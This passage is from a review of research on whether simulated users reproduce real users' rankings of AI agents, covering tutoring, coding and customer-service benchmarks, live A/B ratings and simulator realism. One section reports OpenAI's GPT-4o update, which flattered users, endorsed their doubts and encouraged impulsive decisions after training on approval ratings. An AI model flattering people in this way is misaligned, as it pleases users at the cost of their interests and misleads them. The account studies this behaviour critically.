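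In the learning score, one careless mistake by a strong student can outweigh real progress by several weak ones. On a ten-question test, someone who goes from 2 to 3 scores +0.125, while someone who drops from 9 to 8 scores −1. Advanced participants in the arm that compared models averaged −0.15, which more likely reflects the scoring formula and a few slips than chatbots making people worse at mathematics.

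### The best agent for a novice may not suit an expert

Lee and colleagues also used the simulator to compare nine models, with 60 questions at each knowledge level. The results for three of them show how the order changed:

| | Levels gained, novice | Quality, novice | Levels gained, advanced | Quality, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 15.5 | 6.50 | 0.5 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 7.80 | 0.6 | 8.30 |
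| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2 | 8.39 | 0.7 | 7.96 |

DeepSeek V4 taught simulated novices the most of the nine models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came sixth. With advanced users, Gemini came first. A leaderboard that averages the results for novice, intermediate and advanced users hides this change. Its learning ranking mostly reflects the results for novices, because the best and worst models were 3.7 levels apart with novices, but only 0.3 apart with intermediate users and 0.4 with advanced ones, who had little left to learn. DeepSeek comes first on that average, and would stay ahead of Gemini unless almost all the users were advanced.

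The proportions matter more for quality. Gemini led Claude by 0.59 points with novices, and Claude led Gemini by 0.34 with advanced users. In a population of only those two groups, Gemini would rank higher if novices made up more than about 37%. A company that sells to hospitals and one that sells to patients could reasonably choose different agents from the same results. If a leaderboard published scores for each user level, developers could weight them to match their own users.

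For novices, the models' ranking also depended on the measure. DeepSeek beat Gemini on learning but scored well below it on quality, and its replies overloaded the simulated user more. Across all nine models, 65% of the concepts explained to novices were wasted because the user lacked the prerequisites or was overloaded. Of the concepts explained to advanced users, 89% were ones the user already knew well.

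No people took part in this comparison of nine models, so the changes in order are predictions. They are least certain for advanced users, where Gemini leads DeepSeek by a fifth of a level on a single concept. The simulator matched people in only 62% of the contrasts for advanced users on expert questions. Lee and colleagues warn against using the simulator in place of human studies, particularly at levels where it agrees less well with people.

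### Tasks without an answer key

All three studies depend on knowing the right answer. The doctors could agree on which patient needs an ambulance, but nobody could write an answer key for the traveller's hotel without knowing the traveller, because some guests would avoid a noisy street and others would choose it for the nightlife. Agents that teach mathematics well may be poor at finding out what a particular traveller wants.

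The studies do test some related abilities. Asking how a headache started is similar to asking about a missing preference, and a tutor that adapts to its student has to infer what the student knows from indirect evidence. But doctors know in advance which symptoms matter, whereas someone choosing a hotel can care about almost anything. The participants also worked on problems that someone else had given them, and nobody in the medical study had the headache.

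Researchers could also measure an outcome when the task depends on preferences. Each traveller could inspect all the available rooms and privately rank them before talking to the agent. The agent's score would depend on where its choice came in that ranking, so it couldn't raise the score by being charming. However, inspecting the rooms might give people clearer preferences than they would normally have, which would make the agent's job easier. Having half the travellers rank the rooms afterwards would help show how much this matters, although the agent could then have influenced their rankings.

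## Evidence from deployed agents and their users

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose the problems people worked on. People who use an agent for their own work decide what they want, often as they work, and have to live with the result. Records of these sessions are a better check on a benchmark's ranking, as long as they show how much each agent helped.

### Arena's test with nine agents

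*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* comes closest to a direct test. Zhou and colleagues work at UCLA and at Arena, a company that publishes rankings of AI models drawn from people's use of them. They started with 351 real sessions in which people and agents made things together, such as web apps, games and automated workflows. The 348 users wrote in 23 languages. The test had four steps:

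1. A simulator takes the part of one of these users, opens with that user's original request and works with a new agent, which can create and change files.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels each later message from the simulated user as accept, extend, correct, redirect or reject. The end of the session counts as a stop.
3. The researchers turn the labels into a satisfaction score for each of nine agents and rank the agents by it.
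4. They compare this order with one from real users, which comes from about 1,000 other sessions per agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels those sessions too.

The satisfaction score is:

satisfaction = (accepts + stops − corrections − rejections) / (all labelled reactions + stops)

Messages that extend or redirect the work add nothing to the numerator, but they do count in the denominator.

Six simulators went through this test. Three of them used a profile that a language model had written from the original session, including the finished files. Two followed the published recipes of SimulatorArena and τ²-bench, and the last, MIMESIS-9B, is a model trained to act as a user. All scores run from 0 to 100:

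| Simulator | Ranking the agents | Resembling users as a group | Resembling the individual user | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

The best ranker, SimulatorArena's simulator, came only fourth at resembling users as a group and joint fourth at resembling individuals.

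Kendall's tau was 0.67 for SimulatorArena's simulator and 0.44 for the one built on Sonnet 5. If there were no ties, SimulatorArena's simulator put 6 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order and the Sonnet 5 simulator put 10. A random order would reach 0.44 about 6% of the time but 0.67 less than 1% of the time, so SimulatorArena's simulator almost certainly did better than chance. The difference between the two simulators is less certain, because it is only four pairs, and moving a single agent by four places could change that many.

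The ranking column is the average of 100 times tau and a score for how well the simulator reproduced the spacing between agents. Calculated from the published figures, the spacing scores were about 50 for Sonnet 5 and 47 for SimulatorArena's simulator. So Sonnet 5 put more pairs of agents in the wrong order but reproduced the spacing slightly better.

This test has two advantages over the earlier ones. First, the reference ranking comes from people other than those the simulators imitated, so a profile can't already contain the reactions it is supposed to predict. Second, the ranking is based on many sessions. If satisfaction scores for single sessions have a standard deviation of about 0.5, then 1,000 sessions are enough to estimate an agent's average to within about 0.03.

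### What the satisfaction score counts

Nobody asked these users whether they were satisfied. The score infers it from their messages, and the formula gives odd results for some quite ordinary behaviour:

| What the user does after the agent's first reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Leaves | 1/1 = 1 |
| Accepts the work, then leaves | 2/2 = 1 |
| Accepts it, asks for three additions, then leaves | 2/5 = 0.4 |
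| Corrects it twice, accepts it, then leaves | 0/4 = 0 |

People often stop because they have what they came for, but if someone gives up in disgust, the agent still gets a perfect score for that session. A person who likes the result enough to keep building on it lowers the agent's average. An agent that drives many people away early could therefore outrank one that people stay with.

Short messages are hard to label as well. In one real session, a user asked for an app that makes free calls, and the agent explained that it couldn't build an installable one. The user replied "ok", which could mean acceptance, resignation or just politeness.

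Using the same labeller for real and simulated sessions can also inflate tau. Using a different labeller for the real sessions would reduce this risk, and asking a few hundred users how their sessions went would show how well the labels match their opinions.

A simulated user's acceptance can also be weak evidence that an agent did what was asked. In two replays of the same session, the user wanted a package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. One agent delivered both image files. The other delivered no images, only prompts for the user to paste into a separate image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". In another replay, the simulated user noticed that an image fell short of the 8K resolution specified in its profile but accepted it anyway, which the real user never did.

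Some errors in the profiles could unfairly penalize an agent. One user asked for accurate speech software that could run on an ordinary processor, and the original agent chose two programs. The profile recorded those programs as the user's requirements. If a new agent picked something equally good, the simulated user might still insist on the old choice.

### Coding sessions replayed with new agents

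Programming suits this kind of research because programming tools record the whole session, including the code. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 recorded sessions into benchmark tasks. The agent starts with the code as it stood when the real session began. After each of the agent's turns, a simulated user either stays silent or sends a message based on what the real user said later. A rater model checks the final code against a fixed list of goals.

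Of seven models, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate, at 63%, and MiniMax-2.7 had the lowest, at 40%. The more successful models also needed fewer corrections from the simulated user, with a correlation of −0.92 across the seven. A negative correlation was nearly inevitable, because the simulated user has instructions to step in when the work goes wrong. It doesn't show how often real people would have corrected each model.

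Wu and colleagues also showed annotators pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user. The annotators mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Wu and colleagues didn't check whether real users would have ranked the seven models in the same order.

The choice of sessions could also affect the ranking. Filtering reduced 11,260 sessions to 109 tasks, less than 1%. The filters removed sessions that depended on private accounts or live services, and sessions in which the user had written most of the final code. Some of those users had presumably lost patience with the agent and done the job themselves, and a benchmark of helpfulness should include such cases.

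*SWE-chat* (2026) supplied 48 of the 109 tasks, the largest share. It is a growing collection of real sessions, with more than 229,000 user messages from over 700 code repositories. It contains no simulated users and doesn't rank agents by itself. The developers in it work on public code and chose to install a tool that logs their sessions, so they may differ a good deal from, for example, people who write code for a bank.

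Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, gave the simulated user more freedom. From each recorded session, a language model works out what the user wanted, what would have satisfied them and what prompted each request. If the real user objected to the agent saving its changes too early, the simulated user objects only if the new agent does the same thing. An agent's score is:

share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

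Both message counts leave out the opening request. An agent that needs two messages where the real user sent five has its score doubled.

They tested the simulator by comparing two agents, one instructed to avoid everything the real user had objected to and the other instructed to repeat it. The first agent should have won, and with this simulator it won on 52 of 89 tasks, lost on 23 and tied on the rest. With the simulator from *SWE-Together*, its advantage was small enough to be chance, largely because that simulator had no suitable message when the agent did something new, so it told the agent to carry on.

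Kim and colleagues then ranked five models on 58 tasks and compared the order with Arena's ranking from real people's coding sessions, along with two other benchmarks:

| | Real users (Agent Arena) | *SWE-WhatIf* | *SWE-Together* | DeepSWE, no user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
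| GPT-6 Luna | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Kendall's tau with real users | | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, of 10 | | 1 | 2 | 2, and one tie |

*SWE-WhatIf* did best, but it got only one fewer pair wrong than the next-best benchmark. A random order of five models would get at most one pair wrong 4% of the time and at most two wrong 12% of the time. DeepSWE, which has no simulated user, also got only two pairs wrong. On this evidence, a simulated user may improve a coding benchmark's ranking a little, or not at all.

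The models' ranking changed with the type of task. GPT-6 Sol came first on the 35 tasks where none of the user's requests depended on what happened during the task, and fourth on the 23 where some did, such as a request made in response to a failed test. It also came first when the opening request was detailed, while Claude Opus 5.5 came first when it was brief. The groups are small and each model attempted each task only once, so these differences may not hold up in repeated tests. If they do, a simulated user that puts too much in its opening request would favour GPT-6 Sol over Opus.

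In a separate study, 16 developers supplied their own sessions and predicted how three agents would rank on them. After reading replays with the agents' names hidden, 14 changed their rankings and 10 changed their first choice. Many decided that a smaller, cheaper model would be good enough. It is unclear whether the revised rankings were correct, since each replay lasted at most three turns and nobody followed up to see how the chosen agents worked out.

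### Live ratings that disagree with benchmarks

A company with enough users can run an A/B test, which randomly gives people different versions of a product. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, did this with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Users could rate each piece of work from one to five stars. The study covered 15,000 users and over 36,000 sessions.

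Users rated the agent 5.9% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.8% lower with GPT-5 than with Sonnet 4. GPT-5 nevertheless beat Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks in the comparison. The table gives GPT-5's lead over Sonnet 4 in percent, with a minus sign where Sonnet 4 was ahead:

| Type of work | Users' ratings | Matching benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 4.0 | 21.8 |
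| Repairing automated builds | 24.1 | 28.9 |
| Fixing issues in existing code | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1 | 15.8 |
| Research | −7.8 | 14.6 |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9 | 19.0 |

Most of these benchmarks are static, so the study is better evidence about tests without users than about tests with simulated users. The exception is the benchmark for vaguely described issues, which Chen and colleagues say uses simulated users. It ranked GPT-5 above Sonnet 4, whereas people preferred Sonnet 4, but both ranked Sonnet 4 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these groups have as few as 35 ratings. With that many for each model, the margin of error would be about 14%, so the disagreement over GPT-5 could easily be chance.

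The published correlation between the two columns is −0.18 in the paper's table and −0.11 in its text, but the seven pairs of figures give about +0.3. The correlation matters little for ranking agents because it is calculated across types of work, not across agents. The overall reversal is the stronger finding, though it depends on what people use the agent for. Writing new programs was among the most common jobs, and it was the one for which users liked GPT-5 least.

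Only about 5% of interactions received a rating, so the researchers trained a model to predict the missing ones and combined its predictions with the real ratings. They report that this made confidence intervals about 40% narrower, but the predictions seem too inaccurate to explain this. Their correlation with real ratings was 0.29 at best, which should narrow an interval by only about 4% under the 1 − r² rule for variance. A 40% reduction would take a correlation of 0.8. The model may have looked more accurate than it was because it had trained on some of the same ratings. The preference for Sonnet 4 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet depends on the narrower interval, since ratings alone gave a range from −4% to 12%, which includes zero. The preference for Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 doesn't seem to depend on it.

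Developers can also compare a live trial with a simulated one. In *AgentA/B* (2025), 1,000 simulated shoppers tried two filter designs for a shopping site, which were also tested live with 2 million people. The simulated shoppers searched and browsed less than real ones, but their results pointed in the same direction. This is encouraging, though a single comparison would agree by chance half the time, and the test concerned a web page, not an AI agent. Repeating the exercise with ten versions of a customer-service agent would be far more informative.

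### Reproducing success and failure

Measuring success avoids some of the problems with measuring satisfaction, so another approach is to check whether simulated users succeed and fail when real ones do. Kantharuban and Mueller built CUE for this purpose. It compresses a person's side of a conversation into a list of numbers, then turns the numbers into written instructions for a simulator, such as how much information to reveal at once. It can also generate new lists to create new simulated customers.

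The human conversations they compared it with come from people acting out τ-bench tasks, so this tests simulated users but not deployment. The human success rate was 61%. The table gives the error in the simulated rate when CUE worked from each person's own conversation, in percentage points, for three models playing the customer:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
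| Standard simulator, no persona | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| CUE | 35 | 9 | 12 |

CUE improved results with Gemini, made no difference with GPT and made results worse with Llama. It generally did better than other ways of adding a persona, some of which badly distorted the reasons for failure. With Gemini, one of those methods got the share of failures caused by the customer wrong by 62 points.

The reasons for failure matter for a ranking because, if simulated customers get stuck at the identity check far more often than people do, the benchmark will overrate agents that are good at confirming who the customer is. Even when a human conversation and its simulated counterpart both failed because of the agent, they seldom failed in the same way. CUE's best score for matching the type of failure was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match.

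### Who gives a rating, and what they notice

Satisfaction data come from people who chose to use an agent, stayed long enough to form an opinion and shared it. In the OpenHands study, sessions with ratings contained noticeably more user messages than those without. Chen and colleagues found few other differences between the two groups, which is reassuring, but people who leave early can still distort a comparison of agents.

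Suppose 60% of agent A's users are satisfied and 50% of agent B's. Of the satisfied users of both agents, 6% give a rating, as do 6% of A's dissatisfied users. B's dissatisfied users tend to leave abruptly, and only 3% of them give one. Among users who give ratings, 60% of A's and 67% of B's are satisfied, which wrongly ranks B above A. Collecting more ratings would make this wrong order look more certain. Predicting the missing ratings doesn't solve the problem, because the method assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike.

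Users sent 32% fewer messages in their rated sessions with GPT-5 than with Sonnet 4, and Chen and colleagues think many had given up. The satisfaction formula of Zhou and colleagues would count each of those departures as a stop and raise GPT-5's score. *SWE-WhatIf* also rewards short sessions, though an agent that leaves most goals unmet can't gain much from that. Session length alone doesn't show whether the agent was efficient or the user gave up.

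Users of coding agents can also miss errors, such as a program that stores passwords carelessly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator accepts any result the original user didn't object to, so an error the user missed in the recorded session can become part of the standard for new agents. In the OpenHands data, higher ratings correlated only weakly (0.12) with saving the agent's code to a shared repository.

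How well an agent's code holds up over time could be a better criterion, because charming replies wouldn't affect it. The logs in *SWE-chat* record which lines of code came from the agent and which from the person, so a researcher could check after three months how many of the agent's lines had survived and how many had needed repairs. The measure would be imperfect because bad code can survive if nobody looks at it, and good code can disappear when a project is abandoned.

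### The GPT-4o update

Flattery is the clearest case of an agent that pleases people without helping them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

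OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run before any user sees a model, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. Its release checks included no specific test for flattery.

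The problem may have come partly from training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. If so, the A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured approval in much the same way as the training had rewarded it.

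Users' reactions are still useful evidence. OpenAI monitored feedback after the wider release and reversed course within days. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also pointed out that one default personality can't suit 500 million people a week, so an average rating was bound to hide some who were badly served. The company later said it would be willing to block a release because of testers' concerns even when A/B results look good.

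OpenAI's account doesn't mention simulated users, but a simulator that predicted the A/B test perfectly would have produced the same favorable results for the update. In Arena's test, a flattering agent could get extra acceptances from both real and simulated users, which would raise its place in both rankings.

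## Whether a more lifelike simulator gives a more accurate ranking

The obvious way to improve a simulated ranking is to make the simulated users behave more like people, which requires a way to measure how lifelike a simulator is. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues checked the existing methods by deliberately making a simulator worse. If a method works, the simulator's score should fall.

### Ten ways to damage a simulator

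The experiment used the same kind of profile-based replay as Arena's test, with GPT-5.6 Terra playing the user. The researchers then ran each replay again with the same opening request, files and agent, but damaged one aspect of the simulator. A consistent drop in score from the first run to the second should therefore be due to the damage.

They applied three existing tests to both replays. Two came from the benchmarks SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, and the third came from *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that checks whether each simulated message fits the profile, goal and knowledge in the simulator's instructions. Each test has several measures, and they counted a test as catching a change if at least one of its measures fell by more than chance would explain.

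| Change to the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent and excuses its errors | missed | missed | missed |
| Treats annoyance with the original agent as a permanent trait | caught | caught | caught |
| Approves broken work | caught | missed | missed |
| Stops at about half the original length | missed | missed | caught |
| States every requirement in the first two messages | caught | caught | caught |
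| Pursues a different goal | missed | caught | missed |
| Forgets the user's firm requirements | missed | missed | caught |
| Writes in a different style | caught | missed | caught |
| Helps the agent debug its work | caught | caught | caught |
| Switches to another language | caught | caught | missed |

The researchers' own suite of measures caught all ten changes. This is limited evidence for the suite, because they designed both it and the changes around the same three concerns: the ranking of agents, the behaviour of users as a group, and faithfulness to the individual user. However, several of the changes imitate faults that other teams had reported or that appeared in undamaged replays. In one undamaged replay, an agent explained that it couldn't build a calling app, and the simulated user asked for a calculator instead, which the real user never wanted.

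The counting rule also favors a suite with more measures. Their suite has eight main measures, while the VISTA test has three. If each measure had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 18% with eight measures and 7% with three. This advantage is too small to explain ten catches against five.

A change that shows up in averages can still be hard to spot in a single conversation. When the researchers set their best measure for single conversations strictly enough to reject 95% of damaged replays, it also rejected 90% of the undamaged ones.

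### Damage that makes a simulator look more lifelike

Favouritism is the most direct threat to a ranking. Among the main measures in the researchers' suite, only the comparison with real users' ranking detected it, with Kendall's tau falling by 0.04. If this test used the same nine agents as their comparison of simulators, reversing one pair would lower tau by 0.056, so favouritism put less than one extra pair in the wrong order on average. Individual shifts may be bigger than this average, since favouring the top agent can't move it any higher, and favouring an agent that the simulator had underrated improves the order.

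Favouritism also made the simulator look more realistic on a measure that compares what simulated and real users do, such as reporting faults, asking for changes or telling the agent to carry on. In about 87% of comparisons, the simulator with a favourite resembled real users more closely than the same simulator without one.

Stopping sessions early also brought the simulator closer to real users on the same measure in every comparison, because the undamaged simulator sent more messages than real users do.

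When every simulated user approved broken work, the measure correctly gave the group a lower score. But when only a quarter of the sessions had that fault, it scored a group without the fault above a group with it just 14% of the time. Presumably the users without the fault complained more than people do, so adding a few who approved everything moved the average closer to that of real people. A group that mixes overly harsh users with users who approve everything can have a realistic average and still judge agents poorly.

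Human readers didn't do much better. Raters who saw a damaged replay beside its undamaged twin picked the damaged one 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right, and 53% of the time when the damage was favouritism. Guessing would give 50%. More careful readers might do better, because these raters scored only 68% when the simulated user had switched language, which should be hard to miss.

Turning annoyance with the original agent into a permanent trait lowered tau by 0.06, slightly more than favouritism did. The earlier example of the confused student shows how this could happen by accident, but existing tests can detect it. The researchers needed a ranking from real users to detect favouritism, and developers hope the simulator will replace that ranking. A developer could check for favouritism using older agents that people have already ranked, but a simulator that doesn't favour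 any of those might still favour a new one.

### The same praise for different work

An undamaged simulator can also fail to tell agents apart. In the YouTube channel replays, the image generator failed for both agents. One drew the logo and banner with code and delivered finished image files, while the other delivered only prompts for making them. The simulated user called both the files and the prompts "perfect".

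Either reply could have come from a real person in a hurry. The fault is obvious only when you compare the two sessions, so a test that uses one conversation at a time could easily miss it.

An error in the replay of another YouTube session may matter much less. The real user had settled on a channel about alternate history, but the simulated user chose mysteries of the internet and named the channel Ghosts in the Network. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues classed this as a major departure from the user's goal, although the replay got full marks on the relevant measures from VISTA and SWE-Together. The replay clearly misrepresents that user, but each agent would still have to suggest ideas, name a channel and design a logo, so it could be a good test of which agent does this better.

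### Attempts to make simulators more realistic

The cheapest approach is to ask for realism in the simulator's instructions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on 50 customer-service tasks. Their prompt told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Some habits moved towards those of people on the same tasks, and others moved away:

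| | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages changing to another request or approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

The User-Sim Index, an overall measure of resemblance, fell from 70.9 to 64.6. About 60% of the fall came from the score for reactions to errors. That score depends partly on emotional language, which appears in only about 1% of messages, so a few messages could have changed it considerably. The calibration error also rose, from 18 to 29 points, which matters more to anyone relying on the success rates. The test used only one agent, so it doesn't show how the prompt would affect a ranking.

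Another approach is to train a model to write like a user. Most chat models are trained to be helpful assistants, and this training is noticeable when they play customers. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b to predict the human side of about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT. An AI-text detector gave UserLM-8b's opening messages an average 80% chance of being written by a human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. UserLM-8b was also much better than GPT-4o at ending a conversation where the real user had.

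Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o help simulated users with maths and programming tasks. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when it also played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower score more realistic. They may be right, but no people attempted the tasks, so there is no human score to compare it with. UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, against 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands of its own, so its incompetence as a user may explain part of the drop.

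UserLM-8b's resemblance to people didn't carry over to customer service. In the τ-bench comparison by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, it scored lower than GPT-4o on the User-Sim Index (62.0 against 71.2) and had a larger calibration error (14 points against about 10).

RealUserSim, a method from 2026, gives an ordinary model a profile that another model has extracted from real conversations. The profile contains demographic details, instructions on how to behave and sample messages. Kantharuban and Mueller compared RealUserSim, among other methods, with their own. In one version, they took the profiles from people outside their human data, so a profile couldn't already contain a person's reaction to the agent under test. But they tested only one agent, so the comparison could test calibration but not ranking.

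*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* simulated distracted and sceptical customers. It also tested with real people, but only to compare two versions of one agent. It didn't test whether simulating such customers gives a more accurate ranking of several agents.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested whether simulators follow their instructions. It kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulators. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulator had broken at least one of its rules, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it.

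Jain and Sandhu say they are not measuring realism, and following the rules can make a simulated customer less realistic. In one of their examples, the simulated customer breaks the rules by opening with a name and phone number, as many real customers do. Their measure is still useful for checking that every agent faces the task the benchmark's designers intended.

Giving information too early lowered GPT-5.5's success rate by an average of only 4 points, and the direction of the effect varied by simulator and type of task. Doing so could still reverse rankings if it helped a rival agent much more.

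Few methods for making simulators more lifelike have been tested to see whether they make agent rankings more accurate. Adding user profiles, the best-known method, did not improve SimulatorArena's ranking of tutors. In Arena's test, the specially trained MIMESIS-9B ranked agents least accurately of the six simulators, even though it tied for second at resembling users as a group.

Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave agent rankings out of *MIRRORBENCH*, which measures how human a simulator sounds separately from whether the agent succeeds. Simulators re-enact 795 real conversations while the assistant follows the course of the original, so the simulator and the real user respond to much the same replies. This makes the comparison between them fair, but it also removes the differences between agents that a simulator would have to detect to rank them. *UXBench Pro* (2026)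 is closer to what a ranking needs, because the simulator takes over a real conversation partway through and the benchmark scores the simulator's feedback separately from its wording.

### How much realism a ranking needs

The strongest argument for realism is that if simulated users behaved exactly like people with every agent, each agent would have the same expected score with both, and the rankings would match apart from chance. Developers wouldn't have to work out which human habits matter. This would be especially useful for new agents, which may differ from old ones in ways that nobody has thought to test. In EIBench's emotional conversations, for example, people seemed to like agents that spoke as if they were on the user's side, and few designers would have thought to build that preference into a simulator.

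An imperfect simulator gives a much weaker guarantee. For a given agent, let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that any particular thing happens in a real conversation and in a simulated one. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. If scores run from 0 to 1, then:

|expected simulated score − expected real score| ≤ δ

Suppose that, given enough conversations, every agent's simulated score is within δ of its real score. Then the simulator is certain to rank two agents correctly only if their real scores differ by more than 2δ.

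The AI-text detector gives a lower bound on δ. Its average ratings for real and simulated opening messages can't differ by more than δ, because whole conversations differ at least as much as their opening messages. For GPT-4o, the averages of 90% and 3% imply that δ is at least 0.87, which makes the guarantee useless. For UserLM-8b, δ is at least 0.10. Even if it were exactly 0.10, the guarantee would cover only agents more than 20 points apart.

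Most of the difference between simulated and real users is probably harmless, though. A detector can pick up on tidy phrasing, but that phrasing makes no difference to an agent that only has to change a flight. This supports the more modest aim of building simulators that react to the differences between agents that matter to people. Simulated users could all use too many dashes, or want the wrong YouTube channel, and still rank the agents correctly, but they have to notice problems that matter to people, such as a missing logo.

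It is hard to tell in advance which differences between simulated and real users will affect the ranking, because some that matter can seem like mere style or personality. A simulator that is always polite would overrate an agent that copes badly with rude customers. In one coding session, a real gamer complained that a program was "just like not updating", while the simulated user identified the programming mistake and explained how to fix it. Across the sessions in Arena's test, simulated users played by GPT-5.6 Terra sent messages containing code about three and a half times as often as real users did. Such help benefits agents that are bad at debugging the most.

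The evidence so far is against treating a simulator's overall resemblance to real users as a sign that it ranks agents accurately. A simulator with a favourite agent looked more like real users but ranked agents slightly worse. Across the six simulators in Arena's test, ranking score has a rank correlation of about −0.1 with resemblance to users as a group and about 0.5 with resemblance to the individual user. With only six simulators, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 to rule out chance, so either kind of resemblance could still be moderately linked to ranking score. The simulators also ran on different models, which could affect both resemblance and ranking.

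The early film study by Zhang and Balog provides similar evidence. In side-by-side comparisons with real conversations, 36% of evaluators mistook their best simulator for the real user and another 23% couldn't decide. Yet on one of the two measures, their simpler simulators ranked the three film bots in the same order as the best one did, but a comparison of only three bots is weak evidence.

Realism may still be useful. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues report the effect on the ranking for only two of their ten changes, favouritism and permanent annoyance, both of which they designed to distort comparisons between agents. Results for the other eight would be more useful to developers. If approving broken work reversed the order of six pairs of agents and a change of writing style reversed none, developers would know which fault to fix first. The researchers have already replayed sessions with every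 change, so they may have most of the data they need.

For now, it makes sense to work first on making simulated users inspect the finished product, insist on their requirements and reveal information as real people do, because each of these behaviours could plausibly help some agents more than others. This advice is based on reasoning and a few examples. No study has yet made one of these behaviours more realistic and shown that the ranking of several agents moved closer to the ranking from real people.
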